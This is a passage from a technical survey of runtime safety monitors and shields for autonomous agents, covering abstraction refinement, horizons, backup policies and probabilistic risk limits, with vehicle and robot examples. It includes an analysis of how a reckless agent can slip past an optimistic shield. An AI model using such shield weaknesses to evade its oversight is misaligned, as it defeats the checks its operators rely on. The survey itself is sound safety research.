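Braking never makes this predicate false. One step of braking reduces both the distance to the wall and the stopping distance by 0.5v − 0.625 metres. If the vehicle stops partway through the step, it does so before the wall. A vehicle that is near, moving and able to stop can therefore brake at every step and never reach "crash" or "cannot stop". The test finds this strategy for any horizon, so the alarm at 39 m and 2 m/s disappears. The alarm at 30 m and 20 m/s remains, and the monitor raises it with a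 single step of lookahead, although the crash is still 2 s away if the vehicle brakes. A good predicate can thus replace a longer horizon, as the section "Dangers beyond the horizon and the use of backup plans" explains further.

The shield is still too strict about holding speed. At 39 m and 2 m/s it requires braking, because the same abstract state includes a vehicle at 0.5 m and 2 m/s, which would hit the wall if it held its speed. Adding the predicate "can hold for one more step and still stop", or v² / 10 + 0.5v ≤ d, solves this. The minimum distance that satisfies it is 50 m at 20 m/s, which matches the limit calculated in the first section, and 1.4 m at 2 m/s. The predicate "near" is no longer needed, and removing it brings the number of abstract states back to five: stopped, crash, and three kinds of moving vehicle. With these states, the shield is right about both actions at every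 distance and speed, and one step of lookahead is enough.

The number of abstract states hasn't changed, so the improvement comes entirely from where the boundaries lie. Finding these boundaries required a braking calculation done by hand. Predicates that divide the state space into a regular grid don't require such insight, but they have other drawbacks, which "Dividing a continuous state space into cells" covers.

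### Refinement driven by false alarms

Clarke and colleagues automated the search for better boundaries in 2000. Their method starts from the conditions in the program's own text and merges two states if no condition distinguishes them. In one of their examples, two variables can each be 0, 1 or 2, and the program tests only whether x = y, whether x < y and whether y = 2. The nine combinations of values then reduce to five abstract states. From there the method repeats a loop:

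1. Search the abstraction for a path that violates the property. If there is none, the real system satisfies the property, and the method stops.
2. Replay the path on the real system. If the real system can follow it, the error is genuine, and the method reports it.
3. Otherwise the path is spurious. Find the point where the real system can't continue, split an abstract state there so that the path disappears, and start again.

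For the path from "far, moving" to "near, moving" to "crash", the replay fails at "near, moving" because vehicles that have just arrived there from "far" are still more than 30 m from the wall, while those that crash in the next step are within 10 m. Splitting the state at 10 m removes this path but leaves another, from "far" to "between 10 and 40 m" to "within 10 m" to "crash", which no vehicle can follow in three steps either. The split therefore only delays the false alarm by one step. Under the safe-strategy test, splitting the state by whether the vehicle can still stop would have removed the false alarm for every horizon.

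The choice of split therefore determines how large the abstraction grows. Clarke and colleagues proved that finding the coarsest split that removes a given spurious path is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in all cases. They instead use a faster method whose splits are good enough. In three rounds of refinement, it uncovered a subtle error in a Fujitsu chip design that had about 500 one-bit memory elements and that other model checkers had failed to verify.

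This loop looks for a single bad path, which suits the all-paths test, but the safe-strategy test needs a different criterion. *The Second Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2015)* (2016) describes a method that computes two answers for each abstract state. The pessimistic answer is based only on what the agent can achieve from every real state in the abstract one, and the optimistic answer is based on anything it can achieve from at least one of them. The agent can stay safe if the pessimistic answer is "safe", and it can't if the optimistic answer is "unsafe". The method splits only states where the two answers differ, such as "near, moving" with the original two predicates.

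Refinement is less developed for learned agents. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) covers 2022 work by Vinzent and colleagues, who combined predicate abstraction with the agent's neural network so that the abstraction included only what the agent would do. This gave better results than ignoring the agent's policy, but people had to supply the predicates, which the review describes as considerable extra effort. *ProbGuard* (2025), which presents a monitor for agents based on language models, still lists finding better predicates as future work.

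### When the abstraction omits something real

All the guarantees so far fail if the real system can take a step that the abstraction lacks. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 3 m/s² instead of 5. From 20 m/s the vehicle then needs 400 / 6 ≈ 67 m to stop. At 70 m from the wall it could still stop if it braked at once, but the shield lets it hold its speed at 70, 60 and 50 m. The shield first refuses at 40 m, and the vehicle hits the wall at almost 13 m/s. The search was correct, and neither a longer horizon nor a finer abstraction would have helped, because "can still stop" was calculated for a dry road.

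Designers also omit behaviour on purpose, to keep the model small. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, studied a cruise control with four inputs: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. The most cautious model of the surroundings allows all 16 combinations at any time. A smaller model assumes that the driver never presses both pedals at once. If the cruise control fails when both pedals are pressed, verification with the smaller model still succeeds, because model checking never generates that combination. The system would then crash if a real driver pressed both pedals.

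Such assumptions are tempting because they can make model checking much faster. The researchers checked that, once conditions have been safe, the car always eventually either finds them safe again or brakes. With all combinations allowed, the check used 4,906 states and took about half an hour. They then assumed that the driver never uses both pedals together and accelerates only when it is safe, which reduced the check to 1,677 states and about eight minutes. *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) later reported that, for a simulated Mars rover, the model checker ran out of memory without assumptions but finished in 51 seconds with them.

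Their remedy is a second monitor that checks the assumptions instead of the agent. The designer writes a single description of the event sequences the surroundings can produce. A program turns this description into both the model for verification and a monitor that reports any event the description excludes. If a driver presses both pedals, the monitor reports that the car is in a situation the proof doesn't cover.

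The experiment violated the other assumption. The researchers changed the cruise control so that it never overrides the driver. This made the property false in the cautious model, since a driver who keeps accelerating prevents the car from braking, but it was still true in the economical one. In the simulator, they caused a crash by accelerating when it was unsafe, and the monitor logged the violation at the moment of acceleration. In the 2021 study, the monitor took about half a millisecond per event, however long the run had lasted.

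Such a monitor has no lookahead of its own, so it reports a broken assumption only when the event occurs. Something else then has to keep the car safe, and the researchers suggest handing control to a human or a failsafe system. They also point out that an alarm doesn't always mean danger, since a driver can press both pedals without causing a crash.

A single monitor can also do both jobs. The rover monitor in the first section, for example, reports any departure from its model. In *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Finite- and Infinite-State Systems*, Tian (2022) adds a fourth verdict, "out-of-model", to the usual three to report such departures.

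It is hard to decide how strictly to check that the real system matches the model. The shield in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) was meant to act only while the car's observed behaviour matched the formal model. In early experiments, the simulator differed from the model so much that this condition would have switched the shield off in most of the state space. The researchers dropped most of the check and tested only whether the car was still within the region they had proved safe. This kept the shield active, including in situations where the model is known to be inaccurate.

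For models that predict probabilities, one surprising event is weak evidence against the model, so the monitor has to accumulate evidence. *Alignment Monitoring* (2025) scores a model's predictions against what happens over time, without any assumptions about the environment. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) treats the problem as a statistical test of the model that continues while the system runs. (The models themselves are the subject of "Estimating the probability of reaching an unsafe state".)

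Some assumptions are hard to check before they matter. A monitor can compare the vehicle's deceleration with the assumed 5 m/s² only once the vehicle brakes, and by then it may be too late. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that a monitor should classify each assumption as established, violated or unknown, and treat it as unknown when the evidence is missing or outdated. By this standard, the assumption that the brakes are good is unknown until the vehicle has braked on its current road. Even then, an assumption that held at one check may fail before the next. If the vehicle tests its grip every half second, it can travel 10 m between tests, far enough to reach ice.

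## Dangers beyond the horizon and the use of backup plans

A monitor with an exact model and a complete search can still accept a state from which a crash is certain, if the crash comes after the horizon. Suppose the vehicle is 35 m from the wall at 20 m/s and the monitor looks 2 s (four steps) ahead. In 2 s, full braking covers 20 × 2 − ½ × 5 × 2² = 30 m. The vehicle is then still 5 m from the wall, so braking is a safe continuation within the horizon and the state passes the safe-strategy test. But the vehicle is still moving at 10 m/s and needs another 10 m to stop. It hits the wall about 2.6 s after the check, at about 7 m/s, and any other choice of actions would have made the impact earlier and harder.

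A shield with the same horizon doesn't keep the vehicle out of such states. At 45 m, where braking would still save the vehicle, the shield lets it hold its speed. At 35 m the shield lets it hold again, because braking for the remaining 1.5 s would then cover only 24.4 of the last 25 m. At 25 m no action passes the test, and the vehicle hits the wall at about 12 m/s even if it brakes.

Roboticists call a state like this an *inevitable collision state*. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) defines it as a state from which every path the vehicle can physically follow eventually passes through a forbidden state.

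### How far ahead is far enough

For the vehicle, a horizon of v / a seconds is enough, where v is its speed and a is its deceleration under full braking. At every moment, full braking leaves the vehicle at least as far from the wall as any other choice. So if any sequence of actions is safe for v / a seconds, full braking is also safe for that long. By then the braking has stopped the vehicle, and a stopped vehicle stays safe. A vehicle that is moving at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² can therefore stay safe forever if it passes a test with a horizon of 20 / 5 = 4 s.

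A shorter horizon of T seconds leaves a gap. Braking for T seconds covers vT − aT²/2, while stopping takes v²/2a, so the test wrongly accepts a band of distances whose width is

v²/2a − (vT − aT²/2) = (v − aT)²/2a

At 20 m/s, the band is 10 m wide (from 30 to 40 m) with a 2 s horizon and 2.5 m wide with a 3 s horizon, and it disappears at 4 s. A shield must look one step beyond 4 s because it uses the first step for the proposed action. With the eight steps used in earlier examples, it would let the vehicle hold its speed at 49.5 m, which is half a metre too late, so it needs nine steps.

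The sufficient horizon grows with speed and shrinks with better brakes. It is 8 s at 40 m/s, and 6.7 s at 20 m/s on the wet road, where the brakes achieve only 3 m/s². Few systems have such a simple formula for the sufficient horizon.

### The largest set of states that can stay safe

If the number of states is finite, there is a general method. Let W₀ be the set of all safe states, and repeat:

Wᵢ₊₁ = {s ∈ Wᵢ : ∃a ∀s′ ∈ Next(s, a): s′ ∈ Wᵢ}

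Each round removes the states in which every action might lead out of the current set. The method stops when a round removes nothing, leaving a set W. In every state of W, the agent has an action that keeps it in W whatever the environment does, so it can stay safe for ever. W contains every state from which the agent can stay safe for ever, because in each such state the agent has an action that leads only to other such states, so no round removes any of them.

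If there are n safe states, at most n rounds can remove any, because each of those rounds removes at least one. After i rounds, Wᵢ contains exactly the states that pass the test Can(s, i) from the section on searching, so bounded lookahead is the same computation stopped after H rounds. The states in W_H but not in W are the ones that pass the test although they are already lost. A horizon of n steps is therefore always enough, though a much shorter one usually is too.

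For the vehicle at 20 m/s, a state stays in the set after the first round only if it is more than 9.4 m from the wall. Rounds two to eight raise this limit to 17.5, 24.4, 30, 34.4, 37.5, 39.4 and 40 m, and further rounds change nothing. The vehicle has infinitely many states, so the bound of n rounds doesn't apply, but the iteration still ends because a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s or less can always stop within eight steps.

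Classical shields compute W before the agent runs, so they have no horizon at run time. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) describes the computation as a game where the agent and the environment take turns, and the agent wins if the play never leaves the safe states. An efficient version of the iteration takes time proportional to the number of states times the number of actions. The shield then permits every action that is certain to lead into W, and can replace any other action with one from a fixed winning strategy.

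Cano Córdoba proved that no correct shield can intervene in fewer situations than this one. Like the safe-strategy test in the lorry example, this shield forbids a run that enters a lost state, even if the environment then causes no harm. An earlier definition of minimal interference would have allowed such a run.

As with any table of verdicts computed beforehand, the main obstacle is the number of states. Late observations increase this number because the shield must also track the actions taken since the last observation. With the 18 Atari actions, a delay of three steps multiplies the number of states by about 18³ = 5,832. For robots, Bastani (2019) points out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* that the computation can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. If a robot has to work in unfamiliar places, its state must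 include the positions of the obstacles, which adds many variables.

### Model predictive shielding

Bastani's alternative is to check only whether one particular plan would keep the system safe. It requires a backup policy and a set of states I with two properties: every state in I is safe, and the backup policy never leads out of I. For the vehicle, the backup policy is full braking, and I contains the vehicles that have stopped. A state is recoverable if the backup policy gets from there to I within N steps without passing through an unsafe state. At each decision the shield works as follows:

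1. Simulate the agent's proposed action for one step.
2. From the state this leads to, simulate the backup policy for up to N steps.
3. If the simulation reaches I before any unsafe state, carry out the proposed action.
4. If it reaches an unsafe state first, or doesn't reach I in N steps, carry out the backup policy's action for the current state instead.

If the system starts in a recoverable state, every later state is also recoverable. The proof is by induction. Suppose the current state is recoverable. If the shield accepts the proposed action, the next state is recoverable because the shield checks this before accepting. If the shield rejects the action, the system takes the first step of the backup policy's path from the current state. The rest of that path still leads safely to I, so the next state is recoverable. If the system is already in I, the backup policy keeps it there. Bastani's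 general definition requires only that the backup policy be safe from every state in I. This last step of the proof also requires the policy to stay in I, which it does in both of Bastani's constructions.

The table shows how the shield acts on the vehicle with N = 8. The vehicle starts 45 m from the wall, and the agent always proposes to hold its speed.

| Distance to wall | Speed | Distance left after holding | Distance needed to stop | Shield's decision |
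|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 20 m/s | 35 m | 40 m | brake |
| 35.6 m | 17.5 m/s | 26.9 m | 30.6 m | brake |
| 27.5 m | 15 m/s | 20 m | 22.5 m | brake |
| 20.6 m | 12.5 m/s | 14.4 m | 15.6 m | brake |
| 15 m | 10 m/s | 10 m | 10 m | hold |
| 10 m | 10 m/s | 5 m | 10 m | brake |

From the last row on, the shield brakes until the vehicle stops at the wall. In the fifth row, it returns control to the agent although the vehicle is still moving. This is typical of the method, in which the shield starts the backup plan when it refuses an action but abandons the plan as soon as one of the agent's actions passes the check.

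The check follows a single path, so it takes only about N simulated steps per decision, whereas a full search may have to follow n^H paths. If the simulation misses its deadline, the shield can reject the proposed action, since the backup action is safe from any recoverable state.

A short horizon N makes plain lookahead miss dangers, but it only makes model predictive shielding more cautious. With N = 4, the shield would block any action that leaves the vehicle moving faster than 10 m/s, even a kilometre from the wall, because braking from a higher speed takes more than four steps.

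The drawback is that the recoverable states may be only a small part of W. For example, a shield whose only backup plan is to brake would keep the vehicle at least its stopping distance from the wall, even if the vehicle could also steer around it.

Bastani builds the backup policy from two parts. The first keeps the robot at a resting point, such as a walking robot standing upright or a quadcopter hovering. The second tries to bring the robot there from elsewhere. This second part can be any policy, including a trained one, because the shield checks its path every time. Some resting points are unstable, such as that of a pole balanced on a cart, which falls at the slightest push. In that case the first part is a feedback controller, and I is a region around the resting point that the controller provably never leaves. The region can be found using a function V of the state that never increases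 while the controller acts. If V starts below some limit, it stays below it, so the states with V below that limit form the region. The limit has to be low enough that all these states are safe.

Bastani tested the method on a cart that had to move right while keeping its pole within 0.15 radians of upright, with N = 100. In runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, the trained policy was safe even without the shield, and the shield only lowered its reward. In runs of 1,000 steps, almost none of the states the unshielded policy visited were safe, while the shielded policy stayed safe throughout. A version without the second part of the backup policy was equally safe but hardly moved, because it could never leave I. The proof doesn't strictly cover these experiments, because Bastani derived the region I from an approximation of the cart's equations.

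### Disturbances and unknown dynamics

The induction assumes that the simulation is exact. If wind or friction varies at random, the backup policy may succeed in one simulated run and fail in the next. In *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, Li and Bastani (2019) therefore simulate many runs of the backup policy and fit a box around the simulated states at each step. These boxes form a tube, and the shield accepts an action only if the whole tube lies within the safe states and its end lies within I. The backup policy plans a path to a resting point, then replans at every step to stay close to that path.

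Given enough runs, we can be highly confident that each box will contain the real state with a probability of at least 1 − ε. The number of runs required grows with 1/ε². For four state variables, an ε of 1% and a confidence of 99%, Li and Bastani's formula gives about 600,000 runs per decision. In their experiments, they simulated 1,500 runs in advance from one fixed starting state and reused the resulting boxes everywhere. As they acknowledge, this shortcut breaks the guarantee, and the method was still too slow for production systems.

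In their tests on a cart-pole and two kinds of moving particle, the robust shield was safe in every run. Bastani's original shield was only slightly safer than no shield. In the hardest environment, a particle that steers like a car among random obstacles, the robust shield reduced the chance of reaching the goal by about 20%. Even with all the required runs, the theorem shows only that a recoverable state probably leads to another one. It gives no guarantee for an unlimited time, because the disturbance at each step has a small chance of being too large for the backup policy.

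The robust shield still requires the equations of motion and the distribution of the disturbances. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) removes the first requirement by learning the motion from data while the agent trains. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state as a bell curve, which is wide where data are scarce. The shield uses this model to simulate the proposed action followed by the backup policy. At each step, it computes an ellipsoid that should contain the real state with probability at least 1 − εₜ. It accepts the action if all the ellipsoids lie within the safe states and the last one lies within I.

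If the decision at step t carries a risk of at most εₜ, the risk of the whole run is at most the sum of all the εₜ. For a run of 1,000 steps with a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 per step, this bound guarantees only a 90% probability of safety.

Computing the ellipsoids directly avoids the computation needed for sampling. Suppose a shield instead simulated K runs and accepted the action if none of them failed. If the real risk were ε, all K runs would succeed with probability (1 − ε)^K. Getting this below 1% for ε = 1/10,000 takes about 46,000 runs per check. On the cart-pole, Goodall's method took 0.75 s to select an action with N = 5 and 6.5 s with N = 100. Sampling took 6.9 s and 116 s, even with only 5,000 runs. Even the faster method would be too slow for the vehicle, which selects an action every 0.5 s.

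By the end of training, the shielded agent was safe in all ten test environments, and in seven its reward was the highest, or tied for the highest, among the methods that were always safe. Early in training it violated the safety rules because the model was not yet accurate. The theorem applies only once the model is well calibrated, and it assumes that the predictions follow bell curves. In two sets of obstacle-avoidance tasks, simulated predictions failed a statistical test of this assumption at 13 of 21 time steps in one set and 13 of 20 in the other. Goodall considers the deviations small enough to accept, and the agents' safety record is consistent with that.

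### When the backup policy gets in the way

A backup policy is designed for safety and ignores the task. If an obstacle blocks the direct route, a braking policy stops the robot in front of it. The agent then proposes to drive on, and the shield stops it again. Training can make this worse, because an agent that explores less and heads more directly for its goal is stopped by the same obstacle more often.

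*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces the backup action with a planned one. It uses the same check as Bastani's method. If the check fails, a planner searches for the five-step plan with the highest reward that passes only through recoverable states, where the reward includes the agent's own estimate of what would follow after the fifth step. The shield carries out the plan's first action, or the ordinary backup action if the planner finds nothing. Safety still depends only on the backup policy, and the planner only chooses which recoverable states to pass through.

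The researchers measure the reward lost to interventions by *recovery regret*, the expected difference between the reward attainable in a state where the shield intervenes and the reward attainable after its intervention. They prove that with unlimited samples, this regret is at most proportional to γⁿ, where n is the planning horizon and γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step. With a common value of γ = 0.99, a five-step horizon reduces this bound by only about 5%, so the experiments support using such a short horizon better than the theorem does.

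The hardest tasks placed the goal inside two rotating circular walls, each with a small opening. In one version, the ordinary shield intervened 239.8 times per episode and the dynamic one 24.2 times. The dynamic shield also raised the average return from −0.9 to 13.0. With the ordinary shield, most agents never got past the first wall because the backup policy kept pushing them away from the opening. Over all eight tasks with moving obstacles, the published figures average about 90 interventions per episode for the ordinary shield and 21 for the dynamic one. In the simpler tasks with fixed obstacles, neither shield had to intervene by the end of training.

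Planning took an average of 0.4 s per intervention, in unoptimised code that explored about 1,000 states. This would barely fit between two of the vehicle's decisions, and the computation grows exponentially with the planning horizon. A one-step horizon was too short to work. The method also needs an exact model without random disturbances.

A better planner can't help if the set of recoverable states is too small. Goodall also tested a simulated one-legged robot meant to hop forward. Its backup policy was a simple feedback controller that held the robot near upright. The shield overrode the agent at every step, so the robot never fell and collected the 1,000 points available for staying upright, but none for moving forward. Goodall concludes that the method's usefulness depends critically on the backup controller and the size of I, and that finding a large enough I for such robots remains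 an open problem.

### When there is nowhere safe to stop

All these methods assume that a backup policy and a set I are available. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) notes the same limitation in the basic, robust and dynamic shields, which can plan a way back only if they have a representation of the safe states.

The backup policy can also be computed instead of designed. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, train a second policy only to minimise the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. They prove that if any policy can keep the risk from a state below a given limit, the optimal backup policy can too. The guarantee holds for the optimal policy, which training may take a long time to find ("Predicting with a learned model of the environment" returns to learned backup policies). *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic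 Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) avoids a separate backup policy. It uses data to estimate a set of states in which the agent can remain with high probability, along with a list of certified actions for each state. If the agent's choice isn't on the list, the shield can substitute any listed action, such as the one with the highest estimated reward or the one closest to the agent's choice. Neither approach helps a vehicle already at 35 m and 20 m/s, because no policy can save it.

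A backup plan can also end in a repeating path instead of at rest. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in mid-air, but it can circle. If the circle is clear of the terrain, the aircraft can repeat it for as long as its fuel lasts. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* uses such paths, which it calls safe periodic sets, in place of I.

Other moving objects are a harder problem, because they can make a resting place dangerous. A vehicle that stops on a railway crossing is not safe, so the set of all stopped vehicles no longer qualifies as I, and the induction fails. Including the train in the state and restricting I to vehicles stopped clear of the track fixes this. The backup policy may then have to drive off the crossing before it brakes. The dynamic shield's tests used this approach, with obstacles whose movements the simulator could predict exactly.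 Goodall's method can also handle moving obstacles if their behaviour is known, but handling unknown behaviour remains an open problem.

If other drivers can act in several ways, the backup plan has to work for every response they might make, which requires an enclosure of all the positions they could reach ("What cannot be predicted in continuous space and time" covers how to compute one). In dense traffic, that enclosure can soon cover the whole road and leave no acceptable plan.

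Designers can avoid the difficulty by choosing a weaker labelling function. The rule in the wall example counts a collision only if the vehicle itself is moving. Under that rule, a stopped vehicle always counts as safe, so braking is a valid backup policy even on a railway crossing. The proof then holds, but it no longer covers a train hitting the stopped vehicle.

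## Estimating the probability of reaching an unsafe state

The tests so far check only whether an unsafe state can occur. They treat a one-in-a-million accident the same as one with even odds, which makes them useless for many systems that involve chance. Suppose that in each half second of braking there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the vehicle's tyres find no grip and it keeps its speed. In the worst case the vehicle never slows down and covers 80 m within the eight-step horizon. The safe-strategy test therefore rejects both holding and braking at any distance up to 80 m, although the chance of losing grip eight times in a row is 1 in 10²⁴. With unlimited lookahead, the test rejects every vehicle moving towards the wall, even from a kilometre away. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, criticise classical shields for the same reason, noting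 that they may block most actions.

A monitor can instead compute the probability of reaching an unsafe state and flag the action only if that probability is too high. This requires a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a transition system that also gives the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a leads from state s to state s′.

Over an unlimited run, however, the probability of a violation is often one. If every step carries a risk of at least ε, whatever happened before, the chance of surviving n steps is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. With ε = 1/10,000 and two decisions per second, at least half of all runs contain a violation within 58 minutes. The long-run probability of a violation is below one only if the risk can end, for instance because the vehicle parks. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) gives this as a reason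 for a finite horizon, and adds that errors in the model's probabilities may also build up over a long run.

### The probability of staying safe for H steps

Let P(s, h) be the highest probability with which the agent can stay safe for h more steps from state s. It is 0 if s is unsafe. If s is safe, P(s, 0) = 1, and for h > 0

P(s, h) = maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) · P(s′, h − 1)

This calculation is a quantitative version of the safe-strategy test. The maximum over actions replaces "for some action", and the average over the next states replaces "for every response". Without the maximum, the calculation gives the value of one particular action, and 1 minus that value is the action's risk.

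Take a vehicle behind a lorry, with three states: "clear", "close" and "crash". If the vehicle holds its speed when clear, it stays clear with probability 0.9 and gets close with probability 0.1. If it brakes when clear, these probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. When close, braking leads back to clear with probability 0.9 and to a crash with probability 0.1, while holding leads to close or to a crash with probability 0.5 each. The recursion starts from the values for h = 0 and works backwards:

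| Steps left (h) | Clear, hold | Clear, brake | Close, hold | Close, brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9891 | 0.99801 | 0.45 | 0.8991 |

For example, the value of holding when clear with three steps left is 0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9891. Each row is computed from only the best values in the row above, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the horizon.

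The example also shows why a very long horizon gives a shield little basis for choosing between actions. Over 1,000 steps, the risk from "clear" is 62.9% if the vehicle brakes now and 63.2% if it holds, even if it always takes the safest action afterwards. The two figures are close because an accident will probably happen later whichever action the vehicle takes now.

A shield needs a threshold to decide which actions to allow. An absolute threshold allows every action whose risk is at most, say, 1%. When the vehicle is clear, this permits holding speed with a horizon of two steps (risk 1%) but not with three (1.09%). When it is close, even braking has a risk of 10%, so no action qualifies and the shield has to use the safest one. Könighofer and colleagues generally use a relative threshold δ. They allow an action if δ times its risk is no more than the risk of the safest action, so at least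 one action is always allowed. With δ = 0.1, an action may be up to ten times as risky as the safest one. When the vehicle is close, it may therefore hold its speed at a risk of 55%, since braking has a risk of 10%. If the safest action has no risk, the rule blocks every action that has any. Heck and colleagues saw this in all four of their test environments, where the relative shield was as strict as a classical one.

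### Computing the risk while the agent is busy

The recursion needs a list of states, which quickly becomes too long when several agents are moving. Many agents don't decide at every step, so Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues proposed in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) that the shield use the time between decisions to analyse the agent's next choices. They extended this method in the 2022 paper. For example, while a service robot moves along a corridor, the shield can analyse the choices it will have at the next crossing.

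1. When the agent enters a corridor, the shield records the positions of all agents.
2. It works out where the other agents could be when the agent reaches the crossing, and with what probability. For this it needs a model of how often they choose each route.
3. From each of these situations, it adds all the states that the agents can reach in the next h turns.
4. It runs the recursion backwards through this small MDP to find the lowest risk the agent can achieve after each possible choice.
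5. When the agent arrives, the shield blocks the choices that are too risky.

If another agent picks a route in the meantime, the shield can repeat the analysis from the new situation and reuse most of the results. The risks it computes are optimistic in one respect, because they assume the agent always acts as safely as possible after its next choice.

The researchers tested the shield on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which a snake must not hit its opponent or itself. They timed 200 analyses for each horizon. Up to 17 steps, every analysis took less than a second. At 20 steps the average was still under a second, but the slowest took about three seconds. Near 30 steps the average exceeded ten seconds. An earlier shield for a similar game, with a horizon of 10, took about six hours to compute in advance.

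In an experiment with a horizon of 15, a learning agent with the shield never lost a game through a collision during training. After training, it won 96 of 100 games, while an agent trained without a shield won 54. But the agents came to depend on the shield. In a later experiment, a neural network trained with a shield won 906 of 1,000 games with the shield on and 698 with it off, while one trained and tested without a shield won 870. The shielded agent had never experienced the consequences of the actions the shield blocked. Penalising it for each blocked action raised its wins with the shield off from 698 to 776, still fewer than 870.

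The method doesn't suit an agent that has to decide at every step, because there would be almost no time for the analysis and the number of states within the horizon would grow sharply.

Such an agent needs a table computed beforehand. Prevent, a framework that Babaee and colleagues published in 2018, learns a model from recordings of a system and stores, for each state of the model, the probability that a property will be satisfied or violated within a bounded number of steps. At run time, the monitor estimates the current state and looks up its stored probability. These tables have the limits described in the first section, but they save a lot of time for a small model. The monitor in *ProbGuard* took 430 ms per decision on average when it computed the probability afresh, and less than 50 ms with stored values, even for a model with 32 states.

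### How small risks add up

If a shield limits the risk to 1% in every window of 30 steps, it guarantees only a 0.99³³, or about 72%, probability of staying safe over 33 windows (990 steps).

A shield that repeats its test at every step can allow far more risk in total than the test's limit. If an action has a 1% immediate risk of an accident, and the agent could then continue without risk, the action passes a test that allows a 1% risk over 30 steps. This is because the test assumes that the agent will be careful from the next step on. But the agent can take the same action at the next step, and it passes again. An agent that does this every time has a 74% probability of surviving 30 steps and a 0.005% probability of surviving 990. The shield of Brorholt and colleagues works this way. They point out that it ignores the risk the agent has already taken, which keeps the computation manageable.

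One remedy is to divide the total allowed risk among the steps. But a total of 1% over 990 steps leaves about 0.001% per step, and few actions in an uncertain environment are that safe. Letting the agent use the allowed risk where it needs it is less wasteful, but requires a shield with memory. In an example from Heck and colleagues, the agent chooses twice between a harmless action and one with a 10% risk, and then faces an unavoidable 10% risk. If the limit for the whole run is 20%, the agent may take the risky action once, for a total risk of 19%, but not twice, which would raise the total to 27.1%. Whether the shield should allow the risky action at the second choice therefore depends on whether the agent took it at the first.

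Memory doesn't fully solve the problem, because Heck and colleagues proved that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1 there is an MDP for which no shield can both keep every agent within the limit and avoid interfering with safe ones. The proof needs only five states. Suppose the limit is 50% and a coin toss sends the agent to one of two junctions, A or B. At each junction, it can drive on safely or take an action that always causes a crash. An agent that is reckless only at A crashes in half of all runs, as does one that is reckless only at B. Both are within the limit, so the shield must let them act. The limit applies across all possible runs, but the shield observes only one, and in any single run an agent that is reckless at both junctions behaves like one of these two. The shield therefore lets it act too, and it always crashes.

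The designer must therefore choose what to give up. The *optimistic shield* assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible wherever the shield can't observe it. At each step, it subtracts the lowest available risk from the risk of the agent's choice and multiplies the difference by the probability of the run so far. The shield starts blocking once the sum of these amounts exceeds the allowance. It never interferes with a safe agent, but it lets the agent that is reckless at both junctions crash, because each junction on its own adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which doesn't exceed the allowance of 0.5. The *pessimistic shield* assumes the worst wherever it can't observe the agent. It keeps every agent within the limit, but in the experiments it was about as strict as a classical shield.

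Heck and colleagues also build a shield between these extremes. It starts by allowing only the safest actions, then goes through a record of the agent's past choices. It adds each choice to its list of permitted choices if the worst agent it would then allow stays within the limit. In the example, it permits recklessness at whichever junction comes first in the record and forbids it at the other. The shield may extend its list between runs but not during one. Otherwise it could add A whenever the coin leads to A and B whenever it leads to B, and the reckless agent would again crash every time.

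In one test, a simulated delivery drone would crash in 24% of runs without a shield, above the limit of 20%. A classical shield prevented all crashes but allowed only 20.7% of the drone's choices. A shield with a fixed risk allowance at each step allowed every choice, so the risk stayed at 24%. The new shield allowed 65.6% of the choices and lowered the risk to exactly 20%. The new shield needs a lot of data, though. In most environments the list grew little after about 40,000 choices, but with this drone it was still growing.

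The agent can also help the shield by declaring its intentions. In the shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the agent starts with a budget, which is the maximum total probability of a violation it is allowed. With each action, it requests a budget for each state that could follow. The shield requires that the probability-weighted average of these requests doesn't exceed the current budget, and that each request covers the unavoidable risk in that state. In the coin example, the agent can request 1 at A and 0 at B, or the reverse, since both average 0.5, but it can't request 1 at both. The shield therefore keeps every agent within the limit while still allowing every safe one. This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, which concerns shields that observe only what the agent does in the current run. A drawback is that the agent has to learn to plan its budget as well as its actions.

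### Probabilities learned from data

All these guarantees depend on the probabilities in the model, which usually come from a limited number of observations. If an action led to an accident in 2 of 100 trials, its real risk could easily be 1% or 5%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore replace each probability with an interval, and their shield uses the most dangerous values within the intervals. They choose the intervals so that, with 95% confidence, all of them contain the real values.

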